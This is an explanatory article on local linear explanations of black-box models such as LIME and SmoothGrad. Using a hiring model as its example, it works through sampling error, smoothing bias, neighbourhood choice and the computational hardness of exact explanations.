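# Local linear explanations estimated by random sampling: where the error comes from and how it compounds

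## What a local linear explanation is

A local linear explanation describes how a model's output responds to small changes around one particular input. It gives a slope for each number in the input, which is how much the output rises or falls per unit of change in that number. Machine learning researchers developed these explanations for models that nobody can understand by reading their formula, especially neural networks.

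A hiring model might score each job candidate from twelve numbers, such as years of experience, the mark on a skills test and the number of previous employers. If one candidate gets 70 points, the candidate, the employer or a regulator may want to know which of those numbers moved the score, and in which direction. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI products that several firms build together, uses a hiring tool as its running example, and the synthetic inputs in its simulations also have twelve numbers each. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a class action that two job applicants filed in January 2026 against Eightfold AI, a commercial hiring platform. They allege that it secretly gives applicants a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5, and that employers often discard the lower-ranked candidates before any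 person has looked at the application. The suit concerns credit-reporting law, not local linear explanations, but an applicant in that position would have a use for one.

### Models, queries and access

Here, a model is a function that turns an input (the candidate's twelve numbers) into an output (the score). A query evaluates the model once at a chosen input and returns only the output. Submitting the candidate's numbers and getting back 70 is one query, and submitting them again with the test mark raised by one is another.

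*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs for a system, query it and analyse the outputs. White-box access also includes the system's weights (the internal numbers that training sets), activations and gradients. A lawyer who can only query the hiring model with invented candidates has black-box access, while the firm that trained the model has white-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) makes a similar distinction and describes the typical black-box investigator as an outside regulator or response team that arrives after an incident.

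Black-box access is the weakest form of access to a trained model, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), but it lets an auditor query an AI system repeatedly with ease, which is hard to do with human decision-makers. A recruiter, for example, would not evaluate five hundred slightly altered versions of the same candidate. Local explanations of black-box models depend on such repeated queries, because the only way to study these models is to alter the inputs and observe the outputs.

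### Gradients and Jacobians

The arithmetic is easier to follow with two inputs than with twelve. Let *a* be years of experience and *b* the test mark out of 100, and suppose (the formula is invented) that the score is

s = 2a + 0.5b + 0.1ab.

A candidate with 5 years and a mark of 60 scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70. The partial derivative of the score with respect to experience is the rate at which the score changes as experience changes and the mark stays fixed. For this candidate it is 2 + 0.1b, or 8 points per year. The partial derivative with respect to the mark is 0.5 + 0.1a, or 1 point per mark. The gradient is the list of these rates, (8, 1).

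If a model has more than one output, each output has its own list of slopes. The Jacobian is the matrix that stacks these lists, with one row per output and one column per input. If the hiring model also predicted how many years the candidate would stay, using the formula 0.5a − 0.01b, its Jacobian would have (8, 1) as the first row and (0.5, −0.01) as the second.

These slopes define a linear function that approximates the model near this candidate: 70, plus 8 for each extra year, plus 1 for each extra mark. For one more year and one more mark, the linear function gives 79 and the model gives 79.1. For five more years and thirty more marks, it gives 140 and the model gives 155. The approximation is called "local" because it is good near the candidate and poor far away. The slopes also depend on the candidate as well as the model. For someone with the same 5 years and a mark of 20, an extra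 year adds only 4 points.

The sign of a slope can also change from one input to another. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) computed slopes for a classifier that separated one species of iris, *versicolor*, from two others. Petal length and width mattered most, but their slopes had opposite signs for the two other species, because one has smaller petals than *versicolor* and the other has larger ones. Averaging the slopes over all the flowers could have nearly cancelled them out.

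### What people do with the slopes

Baehrens and colleagues use the sign of each slope to tell whether the prediction rises or falls when that feature increases a little, and the absolute value to tell how strongly. Most readers of an explanation do the same, then rank the features by the absolute values of their slopes.

Ranking inputs by slope depends on the units they are measured in. In the example, the slope for experience is eight times the slope for the test mark, but a year is a much larger step than a mark. If candidates typically differ by 2 years and by 20 marks, those differences are worth 16 and 20 points, so the test mark ranks first. People who fit explanations to tables of data therefore often rescale the inputs first, so that one unit means a comparable amount of variation in each.

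The slopes also don't divide the score into shares. Multiplying each slope by the candidate's own value and adding the results gives 8 × 5 + 1 × 60 = 100, but the score is 70. A local linear explanation describes how the score would change if the numbers changed slightly. There are other methods for working out how much of the 70 points to attribute to experience.

The second common use is choosing what to change. The gradient points in the direction in which the output increases fastest. Baehrens and colleagues had in mind chemists in drug discovery, who want to know which modification to a promising compound is likely to make it less toxic. For the rejected job candidate, the equivalent is recourse, a way to get a better decision next time. Hopkins and colleagues give the case of an applicant who uses the explanation to improve their qualifications before applying again. If the slope is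 wrong, the applicant may spend a year improving the wrong qualification. Even a correct slope describes only the model's score, and is not evidence that a higher test mark makes anyone better at the job.

### From gradients to LIME

In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient as the explanation. This works when the model has a smooth output with a differentiable formula. Many classifiers output only a decision, and for those their method builds a smooth approximation of the classifier and differentiates the approximation.

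Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a different method called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME queries the model at many altered versions of the input, gives more weight to the versions closest to the original, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs. The slopes of the simple model are the explanation. "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only black-box access, so it applies to any model, whether a neural network or a forest of decision trees. In their opening example, a model predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can check that list against medical knowledge.

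Ribeiro and colleagues required an explanation to have local fidelity, meaning that it must match how the model behaves near the input in question. They said explicitly that this implies nothing about the model as a whole, since a feature can matter a great deal near one input and hardly at all elsewhere.

The original LIME mostly alters an input by removing pieces of it, such as words from a text or patches from an image. Hopkins and colleagues instead use a definition based on shifting each number by a small amount. They count LIME among the methods their definition covers, though it fits only loosely. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, object that a linear function of on/off switches does not, strictly speaking, approximate a function of continuous numbers. Shifting the numbers is the natural choice for a hiring model with a dozen numerical inputs.

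*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, counted 21,343 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025. LIME remains a standard choice for tabular data. For example, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) applies it with 200 randomly altered inputs for each prediction it explains.

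### Two meanings of "perturbation"

Writers on this subject use the word "perturbation" for two random things, and confusing them makes the mathematics unreadable.

The input perturbation is the change that the analyst adds to the input before a query, such as one more year or ten fewer marks. The analyst chooses its distribution and sees every value. Hopkins and colleagues write it as δ**u**, where **u** is a random point in a ball of radius 1 and the radius δ limits how far a query can be from the candidate.

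The other is the error in the finished explanation, the difference between the slopes the analyst obtained and those an exact calculation would have given. The analyst does not choose this error and cannot see it without the exact answer for comparison. Hopkins and colleagues write it as Δ, the capital of the same Greek letter, so "estimation error" is a clearer name.

The two-number hiring model shows how the first produces the second. Suppose the neighbourhood has only four points, each differing from the original by one year, more or less, and ten marks, more or less. The linear function that best fits all four has slopes 8 and 1. Now suppose the analyst can make only two of the four queries, besides the original one, and picks them at random.

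| Displacements (years, marks) | Changes in score | Fitted slopes | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +10) and (+1, −10) | +19 and −3 | 8 and 1.1 | 0 and +0.1 |
| (−1, +10) and (−1, −10) | +1 and −17 | 8 and 0.9 | 0 and −0.1 |
| (+1, +10) and (−1, +10) | +19 and +1 | 9 and 1 | +1 and 0 |
| (+1, −10) and (−1, −10) | −3 and −17 | 7 and 1 | −1 and 0 |

Each of the two remaining pairs lies on a straight line through the candidate, so it cannot separate the slopes. The model always returns the same score for the same input, yet an extra year appears to be worth 7, 8 or 9 points depending on which queries the analyst drew. The errors average to zero over the four rows, but a candidate receives the estimate from only one row, so the averaging does not help them.

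An error of this kind is non-degenerate, a term from probability theory for a random quantity whose variance is not zero, so it varies from draw to draw. If the formula lacked the product term 0.1ab, the model would be exactly linear, all four pairs would give identical slopes, and the error would be degenerate because it would always be zero. An error can also be degenerate without being zero. If a procedure always made the slope for experience exactly half a point too high, its error would have no variance, and repeating the procedure would never reveal it. The distinction matters because Hopkins and colleagues, in a worked example of how errors build up, assume very little about the shape of the error's distribution beyond limits on its size and a nonzero variance.

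Users notice when an explanation changes from run to run. *ABLE* (2025), a paper on a rival way of building local models, lists stability among the properties that a useful explanation needs. An explanation is stable if changing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, does not change it significantly. The explanations in the table above are not stable in this sense.

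### Where the slopes can go wrong

Estimation error is one of three gaps between the slopes a person reads and the behaviour of the system that made the decision.

The gradient and the best linear fit over a neighbourhood can differ even when both are calculated exactly. Take a hiring model that adds ten points once a candidate reaches 5 years of experience and otherwise ignores experience. For a candidate with 4.9 years, the gradient is zero, because a tiny change in experience doesn't change the score. A straight line fitted over half a year on either side has a slope of 14.4 points per year, because that range includes the jump. Han and colleagues prove more generally that no single explanation can be faithful over every neighbourhood, and conclude that looking for the best explanation without stating the neighbourhood is futile. For a smooth model, the difference shrinks towards zero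 as the radius does, but making more queries at a fixed radius doesn't remove it.

The next gap, shown in the table, is between the best fit over the neighbourhood and an estimate of that fit from a limited number of queries. Hopkins and colleagues consider the exact fit generally infeasible to compute. Extra queries do help here, but they say that estimating the fit takes hundreds or even thousands of queries to each model.

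The remaining gap appears when a chain of models produces the decision. In one chain that Hopkins and colleagues describe, a tool that reads scanned documents feeds a text extractor, which feeds a model of candidate quality, which feeds the hiring tool. The employer can query its own model freely, but Hopkins and colleagues assume it has to take its suppliers' explanations as given and multiply them together, errors included. Knab and colleagues already complain that a person who receives an unstable LIME explanation cannot tell which part of the procedure caused the instability, and in a chain that part may belong to another company.

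## What the best linear fit in a neighbourhood measures

For the candidate with 4.9 years of experience, just below the jump at 5 years, the gradient was zero and the fitted slope was 14.4 points per year. Both numbers are correct, so they must measure different things. We can find out what the fitted slope measures by writing down the minimisation problem that defines it and solving it exactly.

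### The definition and a missing factor

Hopkins and colleagues define the local linear explanation of a model g at an input **z** as the matrix W that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

𝔼‖g(**z** + δ**u**) − g(**z**) − Wᵀ**u**‖²

As before, δ**u** is the input perturbation, but here **u** is spread evenly through the ball of radius 1. The difference g(**z** + δ**u**) − g(**z**) is the resulting change in the output, and Wᵀ**u** is the change that the linear function predicts. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the whole ball, so W is the matrix that gives the smallest average squared prediction error. It has one row per input and one column per output, so Wᵀ has the same shape as the Jacobian. For a model with a single output, W is the list of slopes.

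As δ shrinks to zero, the explanation given by the printed formula also shrinks to zero, although Hopkins and colleagues state that it becomes the Jacobian. The input moves by δ**u**, but the formula multiplies W by **u** alone, so the fitted W includes an extra factor of δ. For the candidate with 5 years of experience and a test mark of 60, whose slopes are 8 and 1, the formula gives 1.6 and 0.2 at a radius of 0.2, and 0.8 and 0.1 at a radius of 0.1.

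The remedy is to multiply W by the whole displacement:

𝔼‖g(**z** + δ**u**) − g(**z**) − δWᵀ**u**‖²

For this candidate the corrected W is 8 and 1 at every radius. For any model differentiable at **z**, it tends to the Jacobian (strictly, to its transpose) as the radius shrinks to zero, as Hopkins and colleagues intend. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) uses the same corrected expression for models with one output, but allows any distribution of displacements. It calls the expression's value the infidelity of an explanation.

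The missing factor shrinks all the slopes equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of features. From here on, "the exact local explanation" means the solution of the corrected problem.

### Solving for the slopes

With one input, this is ordinary regression, and the best slope is the covariance of the displacement and the output, divided by the variance of the displacement. With ρ inputs, the matrix 𝔼[**uu**ᵀ] replaces the variance. Its entries are the average products of pairs of coordinates of **u**.

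The ball is symmetric, so the product of two different coordinates averages to zero, and every squared coordinate has the same average. These averages add up to the average squared length of **u**. The part of the ball within a distance r of the centre has a share r^ρ of the volume, which makes the average squared length ρ/(ρ+2). Each coordinate therefore contributes 1/(ρ+2), and 𝔼[**uu**ᵀ] = I/(ρ+2), where I is the identity matrix. The term with g(**z**) disappears because **u** averages to zero. What remains is

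W = ((ρ+2)/δ) · 𝔼[**u** g(**z** + δ**u**)ᵀ].

The formula multiplies each displacement from **z** by the model's output at that point, averages over the ball, and rescales. It uses outputs but no derivatives, so black-box access is enough to estimate the slopes. It also shows that the exact slopes are the same whether the linear function must match the model's output at **z**, as in the definition, or has a free intercept, as in most regression software.

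With one input, the formula becomes (3/2δ) times the integral of u·g(z + δu) from −1 to 1. This is called the Lanczos derivative, which Cornelius Lanczos proposed as a way to differentiate a function by integrating it. According to *Differentiation by integration using orthogonal polynomials, a survey* (2011), he derived his version by fitting a straight line to evenly spaced points by least squares.

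### An average of gradients

The same W has a second form, which is easier to interpret. The quantity 1 − |**u**|² is zero on the surface of the ball, and its derivative with respect to the coordinate uᵢ is −2uᵢ. Integration by parts therefore replaces the factor uᵢ with a derivative of the model, and leaves no boundary term:

𝔼[uᵢ g(**z** + δ**u**)] = (δ/2) · 𝔼[(1 − |**u**|²) ∂ᵢg(**z** + δ**u**)].

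For a model with one output, putting this into the formula for W gives

W = ((ρ+2)/2) · 𝔼[(1 − |**u**|²) ∇g(**z** + δ**u**)].

The average of 1 − |**u**|² over the ball is 2/(ρ+2), so the weights average to one after the rescaling. The best linear fit is therefore a weighted average of the model's gradients throughout the neighbourhood, with a weight that is greatest at the centre and falls to zero at the edge.

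With one input, gradients near the centre dominate the average, since 69% of the total weight lies within half the radius. With twelve inputs the share falls to 0.13%, because nearly all the volume of a twelve-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. The typical gradient in the average comes from a point about 0.87δ from the centre. In a hiring model with twelve numbers, one candidate's explanation therefore consists almost entirely of slopes from candidates near the edge of the neighbourhood.

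The integration by parts requires a model without jumps, though the model can have kinks. In the example with the jump at 5 years, the gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. An average of gradients would therefore be zero, although the best fit has a slope of 14.4. Decision trees and forests have the same problem because their outputs are flat between jumps.

The calculation is even simpler if the analyst draws the displacements from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ instead of from a ball, because the derivative of the Gaussian density is the density times minus the displacement over σ². Integration by parts then shows that W is the average of the gradient over all points, weighted by the Gaussian density.

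Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) had already proposed this average, in *SmoothGrad*, for image classifiers, whose gradients often highlight pixels that look random to a person. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to an image many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results. To show why one gradient may not be enough, they gradually changed an image by an amount too small for a person to see. The classifier labelled every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. They concluded that a local average is more meaningful than the gradient at any one point.

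Yeh and colleagues give a version that holds for any distribution of displacements, symmetric or not, as long as the matrix of average products has an inverse. For each displaced input, they average the gradient along the straight line from the original input to the displaced one, then combine these averages with weights that depend on the displacement.

### Smoothing bias

Smoothing bias is the difference between the exact local explanation at radius δ and the Jacobian at the input. For a smooth model, its size follows from the averaging formula. Near **z**, the gradient equals its value at **z**, plus a part proportional to the displacement, plus a part that depends on the displacement squared, and so on. In a symmetric neighbourhood every displacement has an opposite with the same weight, so the proportional part cancels. The squared part doesn't, and the bias is therefore of order δ².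 Halving a small radius cuts it to about a quarter. For the ball, the leading term is

δ² ∇L(**z**) / (2(ρ+4)),

where L is the sum of the model's second derivatives with respect to each input. *Differentiation by integration with Jacobi polynomials* (2010) gives the same order of error for the Lanczos derivative, which is the case with one input.

The hiring formula 2a + 0.5b + 0.1ab has constant second derivatives, so ∇L is zero and there is no smoothing bias at any radius. The simplest model with some bias is g(x) = x³. Its gradient at z is 3z² and its fitted slope is exactly 3z² + 0.6δ², so the bias is 0.6δ² at every z. When δ = 0.2, the bias is 0.024, which makes the fitted slope 3.024 instead of 3 at z = 1, an error of 0.8%, and 0.054 instead of 0.03 at z = 0.1, an error of 80%.

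The function max(0, x), which engineers call ReLU, is a building block of many neural networks. It is flat below zero and has a slope of 1 above. At z = −0.1 its gradient is 0. A neighbourhood of radius 0.2 runs from −0.3 to 0.1, so its last quarter lies on the sloping part. The fitted slope is the share of the weight in that quarter:

(3/4) ∫ (1 − u²) du, from u = 0.5 to u = 1, which is 0.156.

It is less than a quarter because the sloping part lies at the edge, where the weights are low.

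| Radius δ | Fitted slope of x³ at 0.1 (gradient 0.03) | Fitted slope of max(0, x) at −0.1 (gradient 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.054 | 0.156 |
| 0.5 | 0.180 | 0.352 |
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.425 |

The ReLU column doesn't follow the δ² rule because the rule assumes a smooth function. The bias is zero until the neighbourhood reaches the kink, and then it rises quickly. At the kink, there is no gradient to compare with the fitted slope, which is 0.5 at every radius. This is an instance of Groetsch's general result, cited in *PDE Identification Using Noise Adaptive Differentiation in Strong Form (S-IDENT)* (2026), that the Lanczos derivative tends to the mean of the left and right slopes as the radius shrinks.

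The δ² rule also requires a symmetric neighbourhood. Suppose the model is g(x) = x² and the neighbourhood runs only from z to z + δ. The best line with a free intercept has a slope of 2z + δ, while the gradient is 2z, so the bias is δ, which shrinks more slowly than δ² as the neighbourhood narrows. One-sided neighbourhoods occur when an input is at a natural limit, as when a job candidate has no experience.

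### When LIME and SmoothGrad agree

LIME fits a line to a model's outputs, while SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that a continuous version of LIME, which they call C-LIME, has the same expected explanation as SmoothGrad. Both equal Σ⁻¹cov(**a**, f(**a**)), where f is the model, **a** is a random input from a Gaussian distribution centred on the original input, and Σ is the covariance matrix of that distribution. This is again the regression formula, covariance divided by variance. For SmoothGrad, the proof uses Stein's lemma, the Gaussian integration by parts described above.

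They also compared the two methods on small neural networks, using one simulated dataset, one on Polish company bankruptcies and one on online shopping. The average distance between the explanations shrank as the number of random inputs grew, and about 100 inputs were enough to bring them close.

Someone who can only query a model can estimate the same slopes as its owner, who can compute gradients. The theorem applies to C-LIME, which fits a linear function to Gaussian points with equal weights. But standard LIME sorts numerical inputs into bins by default, weights the queries by their closeness to the original and often keeps only a few features, and the theorem doesn't cover those steps.

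SmoothGrad's agreement with the linear fit also depends on Gaussian sampling. If SmoothGrad sampled uniformly from the ball instead, it would average the gradients with equal weights and give 0.25 for the ReLU example, whereas the linear fit gives 0.156.

Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for any function. Their version of Stein's lemma requires little more than derivatives that exist almost everywhere. A model with a jump meets that condition, but SmoothGrad returns zero for it and C-LIME does not. The networks in their experiments have no jumps, so their results are unaffected. For a decision forest, the two methods would give completely different results, and only C-LIME's would be informative.

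Another of their theorems shows that if the length of the model's gradient never exceeds G, the exact explanations of two inputs differ by at most G/(2σ) times the distance between the inputs. A wider neighbourhood therefore gives a stronger guarantee that two nearly identical candidates receive similar explanations. It also tends to increase the smoothing bias, so the analyst has to trade stability against bias.

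### Neighbourhood and loss

Han and colleagues put C-LIME and SmoothGrad into a more general framework they call local function approximation. The analyst defines an explanation by choosing a family of simple models, a distribution of random noise, a way to combine the noise with the input (adding or multiplying), and a loss that measures the mismatch between the simple model and the original. They show that eight popular methods are special cases, all with linear functions as the simple models. The table lists five of these methods.

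| Method | Inputs it uses | What the linear function has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Original plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Original plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | Original plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Original multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Original with some features switched off | Outputs |

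Methods that add noise to the input and methods that multiply the input by noise produce numbers with different meanings. Suppose a model is linear and gives 2 points per year of experience. For a candidate with 5 years, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient all return 2. Integrated Gradients and LIME return 10, the slope times the candidate's value, so reading the 10 as a slope would overstate the effect of an extra year by a factor of five. Han and colleagues confirmed this difference between the methods on a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from national statistics.

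Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem shows how much an explanation's error can depend on the neighbourhood. Even if an explanation has a tiny worst-case error over its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood over which its worst-case error is at least d, where d is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could achieve over all possible inputs. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation fails badly and building a neighbourhood that contains it. If the model being explained is itself linear, d is zero and the bound is trivial.

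The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because its proof does not require the bad input to be close to the original. A line fitted near one candidate may fail only for very different candidates, which is unsurprising. The ReLU example is more worrying in practice, because the slope changes from 0 to 0.156 when the radius grows from 0.1 to 0.2, and both neighbourhoods are small.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on the life expectancy data, ranked the features with each method, and then altered the lowest-ranked features. If the ranking is good, this should barely change the prediction. When they added Gaussian noise to those features, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME and Integrated Gradients were among the best. Each method did well on the kind of change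 it was built around, so such a test can't show which explanation is better in general.

### Is smoothing bias an error?

One could reasonably object to the word "bias". A job candidate can't gain an infinitely small amount of experience. At 4.9 years, the gradient is zero, which suggests that more experience would make no difference, but the fitted slope of 14.4 correctly indicates that it could help. If the user wanted to know about the neighbourhood, the fitted slope is the right answer, rather than the gradient.

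Smilkov and colleagues preferred the local average to the gradient because they suspected that the fine variation in gradients is essentially meaningless. The gradient isn't inherently more accurate either, since, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out, it is completely faithful to a model only if the model has no curvature. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing can make an explanation more faithful as well as more stable. But their measure of faithfulness is an average over displacements that the analyst chooses, so this result is mostly useful to people who have already decided which changes they care about.

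A function can behave very differently across a neighbourhood, but the fitted slope summarises it with one number. A straight line with slope 0.156 has the same explanation as the ReLU, max(0, x), at x = −0.1 with radius 0.2. An applicant who moves up by 0.05 gains 0.008 on the line and nothing on the ReLU. Moving up by 0.2 gains 0.031 on the line and 0.1 on the ReLU. The fitted slope is wrong for both steps on the ReLU because the ball also includes downward moves, which don't change the ReLU's output and which an applicant has no interest in making.

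Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, describe smoothing as a low-pass filter, which removes rapid variation and keeps slow variation. The smoothed explanation is the gradient of a different, smoother model, and they call the difference between the two models' gradients the explanation gap. They can't measure this gap directly, so they use the change in how much fine detail the gradient images contain as a proxy. For a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, an image dataset, SmoothGrad reduced their measure of detail from 0.390 to 0.286 (27%). For a network trained with a smoothed version of ReLU, the measure fell only from 0.202 to 0.196. How much smoothing distorts an explanation therefore depends heavily on the model, and someone with only black-box access may not know which kind of model they have.

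They also warn that people usually choose the settings of these methods by rule of thumb. For SmoothGrad, for example, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values because the resulting images looked best to them, and they add that the ideal level differs from image to image. Choosing settings this way may be good enough for a picture that an engineer glances at, but it is a poor basis for telling a rejected applicant how much an extra year of experience counts.

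So the objection holds only if the analyst chose the radius for a reason and reports it. A good reason would be that applicants can gain about a year of experience before the next round of hiring, or that the same person's test marks vary by about three points between sittings. The analyst also needs to report the shape of the neighbourhood and the units of each input, because a ball of radius 1 means something different in years and in months. Without this information, a reader who sees a slope of 0.156 can't tell whether the model responds weakly to every small change or not at all to the smallest ones.

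In some uses, such as multiplying explanations along a chain, smoothing bias is an error whatever the user wants to measure. Hopkins and colleagues justify this multiplication by the fact that the explanations approach Jacobians as the radius shrinks, so the Jacobian is the target. An analyst with that target should choose a small radius, but not an arbitrarily small one if the model's outputs are rounded or noisy.

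## Why the exact explanation is usually out of reach

The formula for the exact slopes averages over every point in the neighbourhood. Written out for a ball, the average is an integral:

W = ((ρ+2)/(δV)) ∫ **u** g(**z** + δ**u**)ᵀ d**u**, over all **u** of length 1 or less,

where V is the volume of the ball of radius 1. The integral runs over ρ dimensions, one for each input. For x³ and max(0, x) it takes a few lines of algebra, because those functions have one input and a simple formula. A commercial hiring model has neither. An outside analyst doesn't know g, twelve dimensions are too many to cover with queries, and for some models the integral is hard to work out even with the full formula in view.

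### Access: what happens between the queries

An analyst with black-box access knows g only at the points already queried. The candidate in the earlier example has 4.9 years of experience, just below the ten-point jump at 5 years. Five evenly spaced queries across the neighbourhood, at 4.4, 4.65, 4.9, 5.15 and 5.4 years, return 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The analyst can tell that the score rises between 4.9 and 5.15 years, but not exactly where. If there is a single jump, the exact slope is 11.25 points per year when the jump is at 5.15, and almost 15 when it is just above 4.9. The five answers are consistent with every slope in that range, including the true value of 14.4.

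More queries narrow the range but don't reduce it to a single value. If the analyst can't assume a single jump, the queries don't establish a range, because the score could vary in any way between two of them. A finite number of queries therefore gives the exact slopes only if the analyst already knows something about the form of the model.

### Dimension: how many queries it takes

With one input, ten evenly spaced queries cover the neighbourhood reasonably well. A grid with ten points a side takes 100 queries for two inputs and 10¹² for twelve. At a thousand queries a second, 10¹² queries take almost 32 years for one candidate. The grid fills the cube around the ball, and only about 409 million of its points lie inside the ball, which reduces the time to just under five days. But the grid is coarse, because in twelve dimensions the middle of a grid cell is 0.35δ from the nearest query.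 Placing a query within 0.1δ of every point in the ball takes at least 10¹² queries, because a ball with a tenth of the radius has 10⁻¹² of the volume.

With on/off features, such as whether LIME keeps or removes each word of a text, the number of possible inputs is finite but can still be large. For n features there are 2ⁿ inputs, which is 4,096 for twelve features, about a billion for thirty, and about 10³⁰ for the words of a 100-word review. Gruber's *LIME and Sampling* likewise contrasts numerical features, which have infinitely many values, with categorical ones, whose combinations grow exponentially with the number of features. Querying every combination is feasible only when there are very few categorical features.

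Cost sets a much lower limit in practice. Hopkins and colleagues assume that a firm would not even run LIME on its suppliers' models, because the fees could rise by several orders of magnitude.

### Hardness: why reading the weights is not enough

The firm that trained the model can read its weights, so it knows g everywhere, but it still has to compute the integral. A neural network built from ReLU units divides the input space into regions with flat faces, and it is linear in each region, with fixed slopes. For such a network, the exact explanation is a weighted average of the slopes in all the regions that the ball touches. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives a closed formula of this type for a family of attribution methods. The formula is a sum over all the regions, and the coefficients in each region follow directly from the network's weights. *Regional, Lattice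 and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an algorithm that rewrites a network as an explicit list of linear functions and their regions.

The list can be extremely long. Each ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with N hidden units has up to 2ᴺ on/off patterns, each with its own linear piece. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) trained a network with two inputs and 22 hidden units, which allows about 4.2 million patterns. They found only 266, which they attributed to units in later layers depending strongly on units in earlier ones. They counted only the patterns produced by their 20,000 training points, so the network may have more than 266.

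No fast method that avoids the list is likely to work for every model, as a short argument shows. Suppose a hiring model has only on/off inputs, and one of them, t, records whether the candidate has a certificate. The model gives one point if the candidate has the certificate and the rest of the profile satisfies a logical formula φ, and zero otherwise. For example, φ could be "has a degree, or has both a licence and a reference". Five of the eight possible combinations of degree, licence and reference satisfy this formula.

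Now suppose the neighbourhood contains every possible profile, all equally likely. The inputs are then independent, so the slope on t is again covariance divided by variance. If p is the fraction of combinations that satisfy φ, the covariance is p/2 − p/4 = p/4. The variance is 1/4, so the slope is exactly p, which is 0.625 in the example.

Anyone with a fast method for exact slopes could count the input combinations that satisfy any logical formula with n inputs by building this model, finding the slope on t and multiplying it by 2ⁿ. Finding exact slopes is therefore #P-hard, which means that a fast solution would also solve every counting problem of this kind. Nobody knows a fast method for these problems, and most researchers believe that none exists, because even deciding whether the count is above zero is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. A neural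 network of about the same size as the formula can represent this model, so access to the network's weights doesn't remove the difficulty.

The argument also works for a ball. Let the model return 1 if t shifts upward and the directions of the other shifts satisfy φ, and 0 otherwise. In a ball, all combinations of directions are equally likely, whatever the sizes of the shifts. The slope on t is therefore p times a known constant that depends only on ρ and δ.

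Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features, is exactly as hard to compute as a model's average output when the inputs vary independently. Slopes also involve this kind of average. The slope on an independent on/off feature is the average output with the feature on minus the average with it off. Computing the average is #P-hard for networks with sigmoid units (which use a smooth S-shaped curve instead of the ReLU's kink) and, surprisingly, even for logistic regression, one of the easiest models to read. Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a single S-shaped curve, and each weight is the effect of one feature on the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Averaging the resulting probability over all on/off inputs is much harder than reading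 the weights. The proof uses this average to count the ways of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

All these results concern exact answers in the worst case. Ten thousand random profiles are usually enough to estimate p to within 0.01, and a particular hiring network may be easy to explain exactly.

### A harder target: short explanations

Many users want an explanation with only a few features, which makes an exact calculation even harder. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) study models with on/off inputs, coded as +1 and −1. They require the linear function to be sparse, with at most k nonzero coefficients, and anchored, meaning that it matches the model's output exactly for the input being explained. In their example, a model sets a loan applicant's interest rate at 8%. The explanation has a coefficient of −0.03 for a debt ratio of at most 30% and −0.11 for a credit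 history of at least ten years. The applicant has the low debt ratio (+1) but not the long history (−1), so the total is −0.03 + 0.11 = 0.08.

They measure an explanation's quality by its relevance error. To calculate it, they take the random inputs for which the linear function has the same value as for the original input, and average the squared difference between the model's outputs for them and its output for the original. They then divide by 4, which makes the error equal to the probability of a different decision when the model's only outputs are yes and no. For an approved applicant, a relevance error of 0.02 means the model would refuse 2% of the applicants whom the explanation doesn't distinguish from this one.

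Koriche and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks, it is NP^PP-hard to decide whether any sparse, anchored explanation has a relevance error below a given threshold. NP^PP combines a search with a count. Here, the search is for the right features, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five out of a hundred. Each candidate explanation also requires a count over the exponentially many inputs that share its value, which is PP-hard on its own.

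The proof by Koriche and colleagues starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's first few variables can be set so that most settings of the others satisfy it. This problem is known to be among the hardest in this class, and earlier researchers had translated it into a search for a subset of features. Linear explanations complicate the translation because coefficients can cancel. With a coefficient of 1 on each of two features, the inputs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) give the same total. To handle this, the proof replaces each variable that an explanation must not exploit with the parity of k+1 new ones, meaning whether an odd number of them are on. An explanation with k coefficients leaves out at least one of the new variables, so it contains no information about the parity.

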